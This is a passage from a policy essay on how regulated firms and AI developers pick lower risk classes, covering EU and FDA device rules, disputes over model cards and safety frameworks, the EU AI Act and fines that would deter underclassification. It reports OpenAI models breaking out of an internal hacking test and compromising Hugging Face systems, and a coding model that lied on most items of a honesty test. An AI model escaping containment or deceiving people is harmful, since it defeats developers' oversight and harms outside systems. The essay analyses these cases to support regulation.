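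On 16 December 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025). It would rewrite Rule 11 to put some software in a lower risk class, and would also lower the class of reusable surgical instruments and accessories to some implants. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) identifies avoiding assessment by a notified body as the main benefit.

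Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the amendments modest and predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above. If so, the proposal would save notified bodies little time.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons expected adoption by that summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026). In May, Gleiss Lutz still described the changes as a proposal.

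The backlog is probably one cause. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that even repeated extensions of the certification deadlines were not enough. But the Commission also wants to cut costs for manufacturers and prevent shortages of devices, so it would have had reasons to simplify the rules even without a backlog. Some of the software may never have belonged in a higher class. Data on how often each kind of software has harmed patients would help show whether the Commission is correcting the 2017 rules or coping with too few reviewers.

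### What happened when devices moved down a class

The best evidence that lighter review can be harmless comes from Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, who studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. Some, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear, went from class III to class II, and others, such as ventilator tubing, went from class II to class I. Rogers compared each type with similar ones whose class did not change.

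After the FDA moved some types of medical device from class III to class II, companies submitted about four new devices a year per type, up from one. Patent filings more than doubled, and small or inexperienced firms responded most. Some companies probably had products ready that they had not thought worth the cost of full approval. This again shows that firms respond strongly to lighter review, although the FDA, rather than the firms, chose the class.

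The safety results differ between the two kinds of move. For devices that went from class II to class I, reports of hospitalisation were 61–71% lower than expected from the comparison groups. Deaths appeared to fall too, but that result is less certain. Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. Companies could cite FDA review of a device in their defence, but lost that defence when review ended. Safety improved most at large companies, which have more to lose in court. A later round of exemptions, in 2015, did not change companies' legal exposure and brought no such improvement.

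These percentages can mislead because the devices had averaged only one hospitalisation report every seven years before the change, so reports could hardly fall further. Most of the estimated improvement must therefore come from a rise in reports about the comparison devices. The result is good evidence that exemption did not make these products more dangerous, but weaker evidence that it made them safer.

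The moves from class III to class II are more worrying. Rogers concludes that severe events do not increase, and most of the estimates are too imprecise to show a rise. But in the comparison Rogers prefers, hospitalisation reports rose by a statistically significant amount, about three a year per device type, from one every four years. Reports may have risen only because more people were using the devices, since many new ones had come onto the market. Rogers could not check this, because only three of the 12 types had usable data on medical procedures. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, discussing an earlier version in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, called the results for these devices mixed and somewhat noisy.

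Rogers estimates that safety tended to get worse when the FDA moved a class III device to a lower class less than about 30 years after its invention, and to improve when the FDA waited longer. For moves from class II to class I, the turning point was about 63 years. The 30-year figure is very rough because it rests on only a dozen FDA-initiated moves, but it makes sense that a regulator can relax its review more safely once the ways a product fails are well known.

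The FDA also chose these devices because they seemed less risky than others in their class. Rogers's findings therefore support careful reclassification of familiar products, but they do not show what would happen if an agency moved a whole category into a lower risk class just to shorten its queue.

### How strong the link to queues is

Whether a queue caused a change and whether the change did harm are separate matters, and the cases differ on both.

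| Case | Did a backlog or a lack of reviewers cause it? | Did more harm follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers exempted in 2001 | Not shown for firms, which were avoiding scrutiny | Unclear overall; exempt mergers did harm in dialysis |
| New chemicals at the EPA | Yes for the pressure on assessors, not shown for the final ratings | Unknown |
| Patent grants | Yes, very probably | Probably more invalid patents |
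| Class III devices on the 510(k) route | Partly, by the FDA's own account | Yes, in at least one case |
| Class II devices exempted in 1996 | Yes, the FDA wanted to free reviewers | No sign of it |
| European medical software | Plausible | Too early to tell |

The evidence that queues cause leniency is strongest for individual reviewers. The patent data show decisions becoming more lenient as the backlog grew, and the EPA testimony shows how such pressure can reach the people who write the assessments. The FDA's 1996 exemptions show that a shortage of reviewers can also lead a regulator to lower its requirements for whole categories of products, and that it can do so without obvious harm if it has good records of past injuries.

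It is plausible but unproven that queues lead firms to choose a lower risk class. Firms clearly prefer less scrutiny, lower fees and shorter reviews, and a backlog on the strict track would increase each of these advantages or leave it unchanged. But an agency sees only the submissions it receives. If a company redesigns a product or describes it differently to avoid a long wait, the agency may never learn that the product could have belonged in a higher class.

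## Underclassification of AI models and how to prevent it

No government publishes waiting times for both strict and light reviews of frontier models, so nobody can measure whether long queues lead developers to choose lower risk classes for their models. China comes closest, with a full filing and a lighter registration, but its regulator has released no figures on companies that took the wrong route. The evidence on AI is indirect and comes mainly from disputes in which a developer's own label affected what it had to publish or build, and from insiders' accounts of pressure to choose a low class.

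### Labels that delayed or removed a safety report

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing its tests, limits and risks. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) called the model Google's most intelligent but labelled the release "experimental". In 2023, Google had promised the White House a report on every major public model more powerful than the existing ones. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), that promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

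Tulsee Doshi, a product director at Google, said the company considered the release experimental, a limited way to collect feedback. But 9to5Google reported that Google opened the model to all users of its Gemini app four days after the launch. Google also said it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after launching the model. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became "generally available", which it did in June. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager", while Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to say it had broken its commitments. An experimental stage makes sense while only a few testers have the model. Once anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, the experimental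 label no longer reflected how many people were exposed to the model's risks, yet Google still used the label to decide when to publish.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Critics replied that OpenAI was lowering its standards, since GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models, especially at programming. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, because it released the more capable o3 with a system card two days later. But outsiders couldn't check the claim because there was no agreed definition of "frontier model".

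Two later cases involved a developer's own safety rules. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, whose score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier safety evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that the updated mode had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

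Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. The inference about Deep Think is plausible but unproven. The four cases show that companies use labels such as "experimental", "not frontier" and "for coding" to explain why a safety commitment does not apply yet, or at all. None of the cases involved a queue for government review, and none is known to have led to the release of a dangerous model.

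### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, but not of putting the model in too low a class. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated it as "High" for hacking ability, the first OpenAI model in that class. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there but could not rule it out.

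The dispute was about which safeguards a "High" classification requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, appeared to require safeguards against a "High" model deceiving or sabotaging the company during internal use. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

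OpenAI's interpretation in effect splits the "High" class in two, with stronger safeguards required only for autonomous models. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the group with lighter safeguards on the basis of indirect tests and expert judgement, while admitting that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. It had taken the more cautious view when it faced a similar doubt about hacking ability. A regulator that fixed only the names of the classes would miss such disputes, because a developer can accept a high class and then interpret its requirements narrowly.

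### Ratings that critics thought too low

The closest thing to a direct accusation of underclassification came in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High", and an unreleased model. Several experts argued that the attack met OpenAI's definition of "Critical", the next class up (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). A model qualifies as "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems.

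Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework put the models in the "Critical" class, but conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough to qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report. In August it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High". The company had a strong reason to avoid a "Critical" rating, which would have required it under the framework to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. There is no public evidence that this affected the rating. Independent experts with access to the attack records could probably settle most of the disagreement.

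A developer can also leave a model unclassified. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with California's AI safety law, in which it promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in four categories of risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

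### Developers that chose the higher class

Developers sometimes choose a stricter class than they can prove they need. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3", a set of stronger safeguards against the theft of its weights and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. About a week earlier, it had made the ASL-3 security standard somewhat easier to meet by excluding some threats from its own employees.

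OpenAI similarly announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the "Critical" class for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra belonged in that class, because the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The classification led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and to delay parts of the model's development and release, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). At first, OpenAI also gave only a small group access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

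These decisions are evidence that developers don't always pick the lowest class they can defend. They are weaker evidence of how developers would behave if a high class meant a long government review, because both companies had written the criteria themselves and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Astra reached its first users 27 days after OpenAI's August warning. A "Critical" rating may also help to sell a model, since customers can take it as a sign that the model is unusually capable.

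Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Under that policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause development while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

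Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, partly because of this incentive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow in practice, but worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Easing the requirements that come with a high classification reduces the temptation to avoid it, but also removes some of the protection.

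### Self-classification in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows companies to classify some systems themselves. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Under Article 6(3), the provider (usually the company that developed the system) can decide that a system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, provided that it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The system must do at least one of these things:

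- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

A program that converts CVs into a standard format would probably not be classified as high-risk, but one that scores applicants would be, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

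No official has to approve the provider's decision about how to classify its system. The provider writes down its reasons before selling the system, enters the system in an EU database, and shows its reasons to national authorities if they ask. Authorities can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The database entry matters because authorities can see from it which companies have exempted themselves. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission sought to reduce paperwork by abolishing the entry for these systems but keeping the written assessment. Authorities would then have had to find each exempted system before they could ask for its assessment. The Council and the Parliament restored the duty to register during the negotiations. The duties on such systems now start only in December 2027, so nobody will be able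 to count for some time how many providers use the exemption, or how often they do so wrongly.

An early study suggests that many companies will be unsure how to classify their AI systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 business systems under the draft EU AI Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the remaining 40%. The initiative had an interest in showing that the draft was unclear, and lawmakers later changed the text, including Article 6(3). The study still shows that a company could easily underclassify a system by mistake.

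Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act does not cover frontier models as such. The developer of a model above the Act's computing threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

### What a lower class is worth

Deliberate underclassification is profitable for a developer if the value of the days saved exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If Halden could release Kestrel 45 days earlier by calling it a minor update, and each day were worth $5 million, it would gain $225 million. If the chance of detection were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $450 million to make underclassification unprofitable.

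The $5 million figure is an assumption. For comparison, Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. Most of that revenue would continue during a delay because customers could still use the older models, but a developer could lose some customers to a rival that released first.

Existing American fines are far too small for a case like this. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and California's allows the same amount per violation. At $5 million a day, Halden would earn back $1 million in less than five hours. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would total $69 million if Halden replaced Kestrel after 69 days. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The Commission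 would need to impose more than three-quarters of that maximum for the fine to be large enough here.

The fine needed also depends on the other parts of the calculation. The table keeps the value of a day at $5 million.

| Case | Days saved | Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 45 | 50% | $450 million |
| Detection is rare | 45 | 20% | $1.125 billion |
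| Detection is likely | 45 | 90% | $250 million |
| The strict review is 30 days shorter | 15 | 50% | $150 million |
| The regulator also withdraws the model for 45 days | 45 | 50% | $225 million |

Withdrawing Kestrel would halve the fine needed to deter underclassification, because Halden would lose the days it had gained. If a day off the market costs Halden as much as a day of delay, a 90-day withdrawal would cancel the expected gain without any fine. It would also hurt customers who relied on Kestrel, as the Fable 5 shutdown hurt customers who relied on that model.

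The calculation leaves out the cost of the safeguards that come with a high classification. OpenAI said that stronger security for testing and training its models had taken "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026). The calculation also leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would make cheating less attractive.

No fine would have deterred Halden in the original example, because Halden did not know that Kestrel could break into hospital equipment. Heavy fines for honest mistakes could even discourage testing, since a developer that avoids testing for a danger can say it did not know about it. The law should therefore also penalise developers that skip required tests or hide the results.

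### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the reviewer to choose the class. Executive Order 14409 does this for hacking ability, since the NSA's director decides which models are covered. But the developer has to submit the model first, so a mandatory version would need to give every release above a computing or spending threshold a short government test, however the developer classifies it. Overworked officials may also be tempted to choose a low class, as the patent and chemical cases suggest. A government can reduce that risk by giving classification to a team that does not carry out the full reviews and is not responsible for the backlog.

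Random audits let the developer make the initial classification. Suppose 40 models a year take the light track, the government audits ten of them, and an audit exposes four out of five wrong classifications. Halden's chance of being caught is then only 20%, and the fine would have to exceed $1.125 billion to deter it. At 30 days each, the ten audits would also occupy one team for most of the year. Auditors would do better to choose some models at random and others because they look suspicious, such as a "minor update" whose test scores have more than doubled.

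Audits are also only as good as the definitions they use. Gallagher points out that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 defines classes of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. She suggests that an independent expert body write the standards under government oversight, as in American accounting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) instead argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. An expert body could revise its definitions faster than a legislature could, but it would need members who do not depend on the companies.

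Checks after release can catch both accidental and deliberate underclassification. The second check suggested earlier for rushed reviews, about a month after launch, could also cover models on the light track. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say, and argues that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. Later checks also make underclassification more likely to be detected, which lowers the fine needed to deter it, but they come too late for models whose weights are public.

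If reviewers put doubtful models in the higher class, developers would no longer benefit from vague evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this voluntarily, but a government would need more reviewer time to do it. If regulators had treated every unclear system in the appliedAI study as high-risk, the high-risk share would have risen from 18% to 58%, more than tripling the number of strict reviews. A provisional rule would take less reviewer time. A doubtful model would start in the higher class, and reviewers would move it down as soon as a short test settled the doubt.

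If both classes had the same waiting time, developers could not release a model sooner by putting it in the lower class. However, this would delay many harmless models. A model that needed only three days of testing might have to wait until day 30, when a strictly reviewed model could also be released. Developers would also still have a reason to avoid the higher class if it required expensive safeguards. Narrowing the gap between the two waiting times would be a reasonable compromise. If strict review takes 45 days longer than light review, shortening it by 30 days cuts the time saved by underclassifying a model by two-thirds, but only if the government has enough reviewers to finish the work in that time.
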